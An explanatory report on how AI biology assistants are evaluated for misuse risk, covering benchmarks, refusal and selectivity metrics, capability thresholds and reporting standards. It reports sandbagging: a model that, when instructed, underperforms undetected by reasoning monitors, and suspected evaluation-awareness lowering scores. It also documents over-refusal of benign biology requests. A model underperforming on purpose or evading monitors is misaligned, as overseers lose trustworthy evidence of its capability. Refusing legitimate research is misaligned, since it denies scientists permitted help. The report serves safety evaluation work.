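# Measuring the misuse risk of AI biology assistants: capability, refusal, jailbreaks and uplift

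## What biology assistants do and what a safety evaluation must show

A biology assistant is an AI system that people use for biological research. Some assistants are general chatbots that explain a method or summarise a paper, while others operate specialist software or send instructions to laboratory robots. Someone who wants to cause harm could use the same help, so developers test these systems for misuse. NTI, a security organisation that launched an international working group on such tests in August 2026, says developers use the results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change deployment plans.

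Evaluators usually consider three figures when judging the safety of a biology assistant. The capability score is the share of biology questions or tasks that the model gets right. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the system declines. The jailbreak success rate is the share of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards that testers score as successful.

An assistant can score high on biology tests, refuse often and resist most jailbreaks, and its developer may still not know whether it helps anyone do harm. Most of the refused requests may have come from honest researchers. The few successful jailbreaks may have produced text that a beginner could not follow, or they may have supplied the one thing a trained person was missing. None of the three measurements involves watching a person attempt a task. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds several of the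 standard tests, lists among its tasks for 2026 a better understanding of how gains in model performance change real-world risk.

### From chatbots to automated laboratories

The simplest assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system trained mainly on text. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 article, contrasts chatbots with biological design tools, programs that predict a protein's structure or propose a new protein. Design tools do work that a chatbot cannot, but they are hard to use. The article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database of structures and could do little with the entry. Few design tools have safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report of the same name, puts the share at 3% of 375 tools surveyed, so the rest have no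 refusals to measure.

Agents narrow the gap between language models and biological design tools. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, call other programs and act on the results. It can choose a design tool, prepare the input, run the program and explain the output in ordinary language. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the think tank RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models and found them good at naming suitable software but not fully reliable at running it. Most of the work such agents do is routine. Phylo's *Evaluating AI agents in biology*, a vendor's account, mentions reviewing literature, reading microscope images and writing protocols. It notes that a real project combines many of these steps, while most tests examine them separately.

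Systems at the far end of the range are connected to laboratory equipment. Cloud laboratories rent out automated instruments that customers control remotely. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* lists AI systems that have already directed robots in chemistry and materials experiments.

Across this range, an assistant's abilities depend more on the whole system than on the model inside it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the planning and tool-calling software around a model can make it perform better than it would without that software, and can enable assistance that the model alone would have withheld. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that a model combined with a design tool may have capabilities that testing each separately would miss.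 A score therefore means little without a description of the tools the model had and the filters in front of it.

It also matters whether work is done in a wet lab, with physical biological materials, or in silico, entirely on a computer. Lee and colleagues worked only in silico and did not check whether any protein their agents designed would function, which only wet-lab work could establish.

### Dual use, and which capabilities to test

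Suppose a student's bacteria have stopped producing an enzyme for laundry detergent. She describes her protocol, and the assistant suggests a likely cause and a control experiment to confirm it. Diagnosing a failed experiment from a written description is an ordinary research skill, and it would be just as useful to someone growing something dangerous. Biologists call knowledge and skills dual-use when they serve both legitimate research and harmful projects. A developer cannot remove the skill without making the assistant useless to the student. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes a model's biological capability as a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm but may not.

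Because so much of biology is dual-use, evaluators have to choose what to test. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) criticised early studies for testing whether a chatbot improves "bioweapons planning". Two small studies had found no statistically significant advantage over internet search. But an attack takes more than a competent plan. It also requires equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and rarely write down. The question about planning is also ambiguous, and it hardly applies to design tools, which do not write plans. Pannu and colleagues would instead ask whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm to the public, whatever the user intends, so that laboratory accidents are included.

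In a follow-up paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that evaluators test what a model can do rather than organise tests around lists of dangerous organisms. Modern biotechnology moves traits between organisms, so a list misses new combinations, and passing a test based on one can give false reassurance. They grant that lists set clear boundaries and still work well for controlling access to physical samples. They would also test first for abilities that could contribute to pandemics, or to comparable outbreaks in animals and plants, because a transmissible disease spreads by itself while the damage from a toxin is self-limited. They acknowledge that conventional biosafety practice gives more attention to common, smaller accidents.

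A test suite built around pandemics will provide little information about smaller attacks, which may be easier to carry out. The proposal to prioritise pandemics was also forward-looking, since Pannu and colleagues counted only one of the example capabilities they listed as fully realised and scientifically validated when they wrote.

### Threat models

A threat model states who might misuse a system, with what skills and resources, and to what end. Lee and colleagues describe an actor who has a background in the life sciences but no experience with design software, and who uses an agent to operate it. Their threat model excludes programs that only display or annotate existing biological data, because those do not remove the main obstacles. Stating these details lets readers see which results are relevant to the risk.

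Developers' safety policies often describe possible attackers vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared twelve companies' descriptions as of April 2026. Amazon's policy specified "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Others used undefined labels such as "low skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Zhang proposes six attributes that every profile should specify: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. These attributes directly affect test design. An evaluator might count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts, or once in a hundred, and the right number depends on how long the imagined attacker can keep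 trying and with what funding.

Different actors also call for different experiments. To test whether the assistant can substitute for training that novices lack, evaluators should recruit people without that training and compare their performance with and without the assistant. A trained biologist can already do much of the work, so the experiment should measure time saved or success in a neighbouring specialism, with experts as the comparison. Evaluators cannot infer the result for biologists from the result for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

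A well-funded group already has experts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes even its "moderately capable" groups as having hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills and sophisticated facilities. Explaining standard methods to such people doesn't help them, so evaluators need to test whether an assistant lets the group produce designs or work at speeds it could not reach alone. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of help raising the ceiling of harm, and distinguishes it from lowering the barriers to entry for non-experts.

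How much each case matters depends partly on motive. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. People with the skill to carry out such an attack rarely want to. The fear about novices is that an assistant would give that skill to the few who already want to attack.

### Capability thresholds

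Developers build these assumptions into safety policies, which work as if-then commitments. If a model's tested ability passes a stated level, called a capability threshold, the company adds specified safeguards or limits release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. They fall between limits on training compute, which are easy to check but only loosely related to danger, and limits on the probability of harm, which address the danger directly but depend on a probability nobody can estimate reliably.

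The policies that the Forum compared in May 2025 shared a threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, relative to other available resources. Anthropic's policy assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Testers compare the assisted user against a baseline, which was the online resources of 2023 in Anthropic's policy and the tools available in 2021 in OpenAI's. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as ordinary tools improve, but makes it less realistic over time. No policy defined "significantly" precisely, so the companies kept considerable discretion. The Forum treats a crossed threshold mainly as grounds for further assessment or stronger safeguards, since knowledge alone does not provide a laboratory or materials.

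### The chain of claims

Between a test score and a statement about danger lie five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Knowledge: the model has the relevant knowledge or skill.
2. Delivery: the deployed system passes it on to the user.
3. Task success: with that help, the user does better at a task.
4. Relevance: the task matters to an attack.
5. Risk: an attack becomes more likely, or its effects worse.

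The claim about knowledge is the easiest of the five to support. Evaluators need questions or exercises with checkable answers, scores from human experts for comparison, and thorough elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to try to draw out the model's full ability. Without thorough elicitation, a low score may be the result of inadequate testing. A high score does not settle the other four claims.

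Evidence of what an assistant delivers to users has to come from tests run through the access path, which includes the provider's filters, the model and any later controls between a request and the delivered answer. Refusal and jailbreak rates cover only part of this path. *BioTIER* (2026) explains that refusal tests measure whether a model responds, not what it knows or can produce. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) notes that companies offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, and recommends a separate report on each major deployment. It also finds that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

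To show task success, evaluators have to study people. The standard design is a trial that compares participants with and without the assistant; the difference in their results is the uplift. *BioTIER* calls these trials expensive, slow and ethically constrained, which explains why there are few of them. A gain on a written or in silico task also does not establish a gain at the bench. With agents, task success is somewhat less clearly a claim about the user, because the more steps the system performs itself, the fewer the user has to complete.

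To show that an evaluation is relevant, specialists need to argue where real attackers get stuck. Evaluators cannot set the dangerous task itself, so they use a proxy, a safe task that they think requires similar skills, and someone has to justify that similarity. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends linking agent tests so that each covers one stage of a continuous path.

There is a real dispute about how much a single stage counts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides the path to an attack into seven steps and judges, by its own account subjectively, which of them a particular design tool makes easier. Some researchers hold that a tool has to affect the chain single-handedly before it adds meaningful risk. The paper sides with an earlier mathematical argument that easing several steps is enough, given certain assumptions about how attackers' abilities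 are distributed. A toy calculation shows what divides them. If an attacker must pass seven independent steps, the chance of success is the product of the seven probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If every step has a probability of 0.5, P is about 0.8%. Raising two of them to 0.8 increases P to about 2%. But if one of the remaining steps is practically impossible for this attacker, P stays near zero however much the assistant helps with the others. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a step exists, and for which attackers.

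No experiment can establish the claim about risk. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times in a report that The Irish Times ran as *Artificial intelligence* in September 2026. Assessing the risk therefore means estimating how many people have the intent, which barriers outside the AI system still hold, such as the screening of DNA orders, and how much the measured help would change the odds of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that no single biological evaluation can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It finds the evidence of uplift strong for information, substantial for design work, and low and uncertain for the full path to an attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same report as Guerra that scientists had not yet agreed on the level of risk.

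## What capability scores show

Base capability is what a model can do in biology when neither its refusals nor the provider's filters limit it. Evaluators estimate it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the published tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are cheap to repeat and make it easier than any other kind of test to compare models across years and companies.

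### Four abilities behind one percentage

A percentage of correct answers means little unless the reader knows what the questions require. Some biology questions require only recall, and others require research skills such as reading a figure or planning a procedure. The hardest require the model to troubleshoot a failed experiment or predict an unpublished result. The Frontier Model Forum categorizes tests slightly differently. It separates general from hazardous knowledge and has a separate category for tests in which the model carries out the steps itself.

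WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests recall. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, many of which remind Ho and Berg of a science quiz. They suspect this is because its makers cared more about getting models to "unlearn" hazardous information than about laboratory competence. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on such tests. By June 2025, WMDP-Bio was largely saturated: leading models scored so close to the top that their results barely distinguished them.

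LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader multiple-choice test of research skills, with sections on figures, DNA sequences, cloning plans and protocols. For the protocol section, ProtocolQA, the question writers planted errors in published protocols, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg also counted LAB-Bench as largely saturated. OpenAI then took 108 of the protocol questions, removed the answer options and had models write short answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model of September 2026 scored 41.36% on this version, below the threshold of 54%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. At least part of the earlier high scores seems to have come from seeing the answer options.

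SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known test of troubleshooting. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists, who answered questions from their own specialisms and could use the internet, averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

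All-or-nothing marking may make that gap look larger than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one independently with accuracy q. The expected score would be q⁶. An accuracy of 78% per statement gives a score of about 23%, and 91% gives about 57%, close to the actual scores of the experts and Astra. The model would still be better, but the experts would be judging most statements correctly while failing about four questions in five.

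The marking rule also affects comparisons between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI first ran VCT in an easier form, with one correct option per question. OpenAI's o1 and the newer o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio applied the stricter rule, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. The easier form had probably hit its ceiling at 59%, so a benchmark can stop distinguishing between models well below full marks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a VCT score of about 54% for an OpenAI model of June 2026. That model also beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks.

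The table below gives Astra's results on the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge help for novices. Because the model declines some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
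| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Models do much worse at prediction. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives unpublished laboratory measurements for about half of 411 single changes to a well-studied human protein and has to predict the measurements for held-out changes among the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that they explain. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI has since added Bio-Probe. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that a model in this test estimates whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. Because the data in both tests are unpublished, a model cannot have seen the answers in training.

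### From a high score to a dangerous model

Anyone who concludes from a high score that a model is dangerous relies on four premises:

1. The questions sample the skills that an attack needs.
2. The score reflects the model's full ability.
3. A user could draw that ability out.
4. No other barrier would stop the user.

The older benchmarks sample the relevant skills poorly. Ho and Berg point out that someone following a published protocol can look up the correct version, so it is unclear how much the ability to find planted errors would help. They rate VCT well above WMDP and LAB-Bench because its questions come from practical virology, often depend on tacit knowledge and are meant to have answers that can't be found online.

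OpenAI builds its tests for novices around tacit knowledge and troubleshooting because it hypothesizes that these are among the main bottlenecks. Some sceptics think the real bottleneck is manual skill, which comes only from repeating a procedure at the bench and which no written question can measure. Ho and Berg give this objection some weight but think it is overstated. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and not all tacit knowledge is manual.

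A model that answers a relevant question gives an attacker nothing new if an ordinary search would also answer it. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), at the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, tried to avoid such questions in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They first divided bacterial threats into categories, tasks and queries, including aspects that are not strictly biological. They then wrote matching prompts that they aimed to make unanswerable with traditional search tools. The final set has 1,010 prompts.

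The prompts are open-ended and have no answer key, so people have to judge the responses. In a pilot with an unnamed open model, 15 specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 responses on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, how hazardous the response would be in public, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it and stop looking. The acceptance scale is useful because a wrong answer could waste months of an attacker's time if it is convincing but only a minute if it is obviously wrong, and an accuracy score doesn't capture that difference.

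Ackerman and colleagues also used the names of real pathogens, whereas most benchmarks use harmless stand-ins. They reason that the public literature on real pathogens differs from that on stand-ins, so a model's ability with one may not carry over to the other. This approach is in some tension with the advice of Pannu and colleagues to organise tests around capabilities, though a single suite could be organised that way and still name real pathogens.

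The method has drawbacks. Each specialist received roughly 200 to 400 responses, so repeating it for every new model would take a lot of expert time. Search tools also improve, so evaluators have to keep checking which prompts they still can't answer. A response that no search engine could supply may still not help the person reading it.

### Refusals, elicitation and underperformance

The premise that a test brings out a model's full ability fails more often than the other premises, and the score is then usually too low. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

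Refusals are the most common reason that scores understate what a model knows, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines to answer. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations, which allows an unusually clean comparison. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models share the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and OpenAI did no further training. They differ in which questions they will answer. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

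About fifteen points of Astra's shortfall came from refusing. Counting every refusal as correct gives Astra 90%, but that is too high. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, answered more of the questions and got some of them wrong. It reaches 85.0% with its remaining refusals counted as correct. The model's real ability on this test is probably between 78% and 85%, so it could be above or below the 80% threshold.

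Evaluators can avoid the guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. OpenAI also gave some versions of its August 2025 open models adversarial fine-tuning, extra training of the kind a hostile user might attempt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the results with those of three rival models, but the rivals had neither the extra training nor web access. The comparison can therefore easily understate what the rivals could do if they had both.

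Even small differences in test conditions can affect scores. In October OpenAI lowered Astra's score on World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of niche knowledge, from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, Astra had web search switched on in the original run, while the models it was compared with had it switched off. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 68% when SecureBio ran the same test with OpenAI's content filters disabled. Astra is unlikely to have less knowledge of biology than Sol. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the company's own biology tests, and refusals may also explain why it scored lower than Sol on World-Class Bio.

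A low score can also come from the test itself. In an evaluation OpenAI has since retired, models had to find the one protein among five candidates that binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a helpful-only version, which rules out refusals as the explanation. Picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time. The zero therefore probably reflects how the model chose to answer, since it did not know that exactly one candidate was correct. Some interim versions worked this out from the name of a variable in the test software.

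The most troubling possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model recognises a safety test and holds back, even a careful evaluator will record a low score and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform without being detected by monitors that read its written reasoning. The finding does not show that Astra underperforms without such an instruction.

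The results for the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are already disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores on tests of help for novices fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio found gains on some measures and losses on others. Thezvi suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated and scored lower as a result, whether or not deliberately. That could be right, particularly as OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had also adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, and the outside evaluators measured different skills, so scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

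### What the user still needs

The expert who writes a benchmark question has already done part of the user's work by describing the failed experiment and including the details that matter. A person in the lab has to notice those details, ask about them and decide whether to trust the reply. SecureBio scientists who worked with an unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, but they still had to supply judgement and perspective that the model lacked.

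The other barriers lie outside the model. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that the necessary laboratories are expensive to equip and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention, but they add that plenty of people already have access to one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also calls physical access a barrier, though not an absolute one. A question-and-answer test can't show how much of a barrier laboratory access is, even if the model gets a perfect score.

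### Why low scores are more informative

A high score implies danger only if all four premises hold. A low score needs less support as evidence against risk. If a model cannot do something an attacker would need from it, no user can draw that ability out, so the other premises don't matter. Reed and colleagues therefore treat performance below that of human experts as a natural point for ruling out risk.

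Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% belief that a model could give real help towards an attack. Of the models that could, 95% would score high on the test, but so would 60% of the models that could not, because they know the biology and fail their users in some other way. After a high score, the evaluator's belief should be:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

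After a low score it should be:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%

The high score raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 15%, while the low score cuts it to about a seventh of its starting value. As the test saturates, a high score changes the estimate even less, and it has no effect once harmless models score high as often as dangerous ones.

Poor elicitation instead makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe. If refusals, weak prompting or sandbagging led 30% of dangerous models to score low, rather than 5%, a low score would reduce the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only to about 8%. A developer that wants to rely on a low score therefore has to show how hard it tried to elicit the model's full capability.

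### How companies turn scores into decisions

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as High if the model can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. The rating is Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Each test has an indicative threshold, and GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily" and says that wet-lab studies of uplift could change this classification.

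Astra passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks that two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring both. That would leave VCT, which Astra passed, and ProtocolQA, which it failed.

For the Critical level, OpenAI now uses four prediction tests, including the one on protein changes. Astra crossed none of the thresholds, and the helpful-only model crossed none on the three newest tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds are hard to set. It used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to help set those for the three newest tests. It also chose topics somewhat removed from weapons, which makes the tests safer to run but makes their relevance harder to establish.

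OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as High again in November 2026. According to thezvi, it has also begun working through four representative scenarios to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. It said that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, but did not claim to have shown this. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, even though they did not find strong evidence in the existing tests that language models enable amateurs. The two judgements are compatible because a low score can establish much more than a high one. The drawback of this approach is that once models routinely pass the tests, the precaution carries over from one release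 to the next and the scores have little influence on it.

### Reporting standards

Outsiders can check such decisions only if companies explain their tests, and Ho and Berg found that many did not. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. That could make sense on a scale that goes above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological testing by June 2025. Companies have a fair reason to withhold dangerous details, but they also have an incentive to test lightly, because a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay.

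McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its six-part checklist covers the threat the test addresses, how its developers built and marked it, how the testers elicited the model's ability, the results with their uncertainty, the human or other baseline, and how the company interpreted the results. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could fully meet it with a poor test.

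Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met, at least in part, only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it. That report also gave no expert scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly about the same on three more, although the experts had taken the harder version of VCT.

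Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies printed an example question. Examples would have helped most with private tests, such as Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, because readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. None of the companies fully described its elicitation, so readers could not judge how much weight to give a low score. None specified what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, though OpenAI has since partly met this criterion by naming wet-lab studies as the evidence that could overturn Astra's High rating.

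## Refusal rates and the ability to tell requests apart

A model that can provide dangerous biological information may still refuse to, so evaluators also measure its refusal rate. This rate combines refusals of people who could do harm with over-refusals, in which the model refuses a legitimate question from a student or researcher.

Suppose testers send two models equal numbers of hazardous and benign prompts:

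| | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | Selectivity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Model B | 60% | 2% | 31% | 0.58 |

Judged by the overall rate, model A looks far more cautious. But it treats the two kinds of prompt almost alike, while model B rarely refuses a benign one. Selectivity measures this difference. It is the refusal rate on hazardous prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, and for refusals it equals Youden's J, an index from medical testing:

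J = (refusal rate on hazardous prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts)

A model that refuses every hazardous prompt and answers every benign one has a J of 1. A model that refuses at random has an expected J of 0, however often it refuses. J is negative when a model refuses benign prompts more often than hazardous ones.

J does not depend on how common each kind of request is or how much harm each error does. If one request in 10,000 were hazardous, then out of a million requests, model A would stop 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and refuse about 800,000 honest ones. Model B would stop 60 and refuse about 20,000. Model A would therefore refuse about 26,000 more honest requests for each additional hazardous one it stopped. Someone who thinks that missing a hazardous request does more harm than refusing 26,000 honest ones should choose model A, despite its lower J.

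When hazardous requests are this rare, a deployed model's overall refusal rate is almost the same as its over-refusal rate, so a company that reports only the overall rate is mostly reporting how often the model refuses honest users.

### The same task with a different target

Benign and hazardous prompts usually differ in many ways besides risk. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of risk by writing sets of three prompts that request the same kind of protein design, such as a new protein that binds to a given target. In the benign version, the target is a human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from a pathogen that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use version uses a toxin, or a protein from a pathogen that either requires the highest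 level of containment or is a "select agent" under special legal controls in the United States.

The 47 sets contain 141 prompts. In May 2026 the team gave each prompt to each of 19 models five times and had a panel of AI judges classify the responses. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J (dual-use minus benign) |
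|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

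Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate, but it refused nearly everything and its J was close to zero. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the best J of all 19 models but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Grok still answered almost a fifth of the dual-use prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered none, so a developer worried mainly about misses could reasonably prefer the Claude model.

A new version of a model can refuse more requests and become worse at telling them apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically on the 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more, 21 of them benign, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. It could not have improved on the dual-use prompts, because the earlier versions already refused them all. The stricter settings may have made the model harder to jailbreak, but Weidener and colleagues did not test this.

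### Answers between yes and no

A binary score also has no category for responses that are neither refusals nor full answers, so Weidener and colleagues used five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, but it fully complied with only 16.2%. It partially complied with 64.3%, leaving out something substantial and adding caveats. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also rarely refused, but it fully complied 93.2% of the time.

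Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth. Only about a third of these partial answers cited a safety concern, so they shouldn't all be counted as caution. Across all the models, hedged answers were somewhat more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%). A partial answer might contain nearly everything the user wanted or almost none of it, and Weidener and colleagues left that question to a later study of the answers' content.

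A model's measured refusal rate depends on which responses evaluators count as refusals. The paper defines strict refusal in one place as direct refusals plus non-responses, and in another as direct plus indirect refusals. The main results use the second definition. Under the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would drop from 17.0% to 9.0%.

The instructions given to a model can affect its refusal rate far more than these definitions do. The main test used a neutral system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. In a smaller test with 36 of the prompts, the team tried four alternatives. When the system prompt told the model to refuse if in doubt, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models in this test barely changed. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more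 benign prompts, 61.7% instead of 41.7%, when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher. A developer who changes the system prompt therefore can't assume that the published refusal rate still applies.

### Three levels of risk

*BioTIER* covers a much wider range of biology than protein design and classifies prompts mainly by the information they request. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed approval in three rounds of review. The benchmark pairs each of its three risk sets with a recommendation about access.

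| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should receive an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow band of the highest-risk information | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

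The evaluators ran each prompt ten times on 52 models and used AI graders to decide whether each response contained the specific content requested. An answer with a disclaimer still counted as an answer. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models answered between 76.3% and 100% of the Related Biology prompts, and most answered more than 98%.

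Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model on both measures. Subtracting its refusal rate on Related Biology from its refusal rate on the high-risk sets gives a J of about 0.73. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same, about 0.7, when the evaluators retested it in July. But Sonnet answered only 3.6% of the high-risk prompts and refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, while Gemini answered 26.5% of the high-risk prompts and refused very few harmless ones. Models with opposite errors can therefore have similar J values, so a published J is much more useful when both refusal rates are reported with it.

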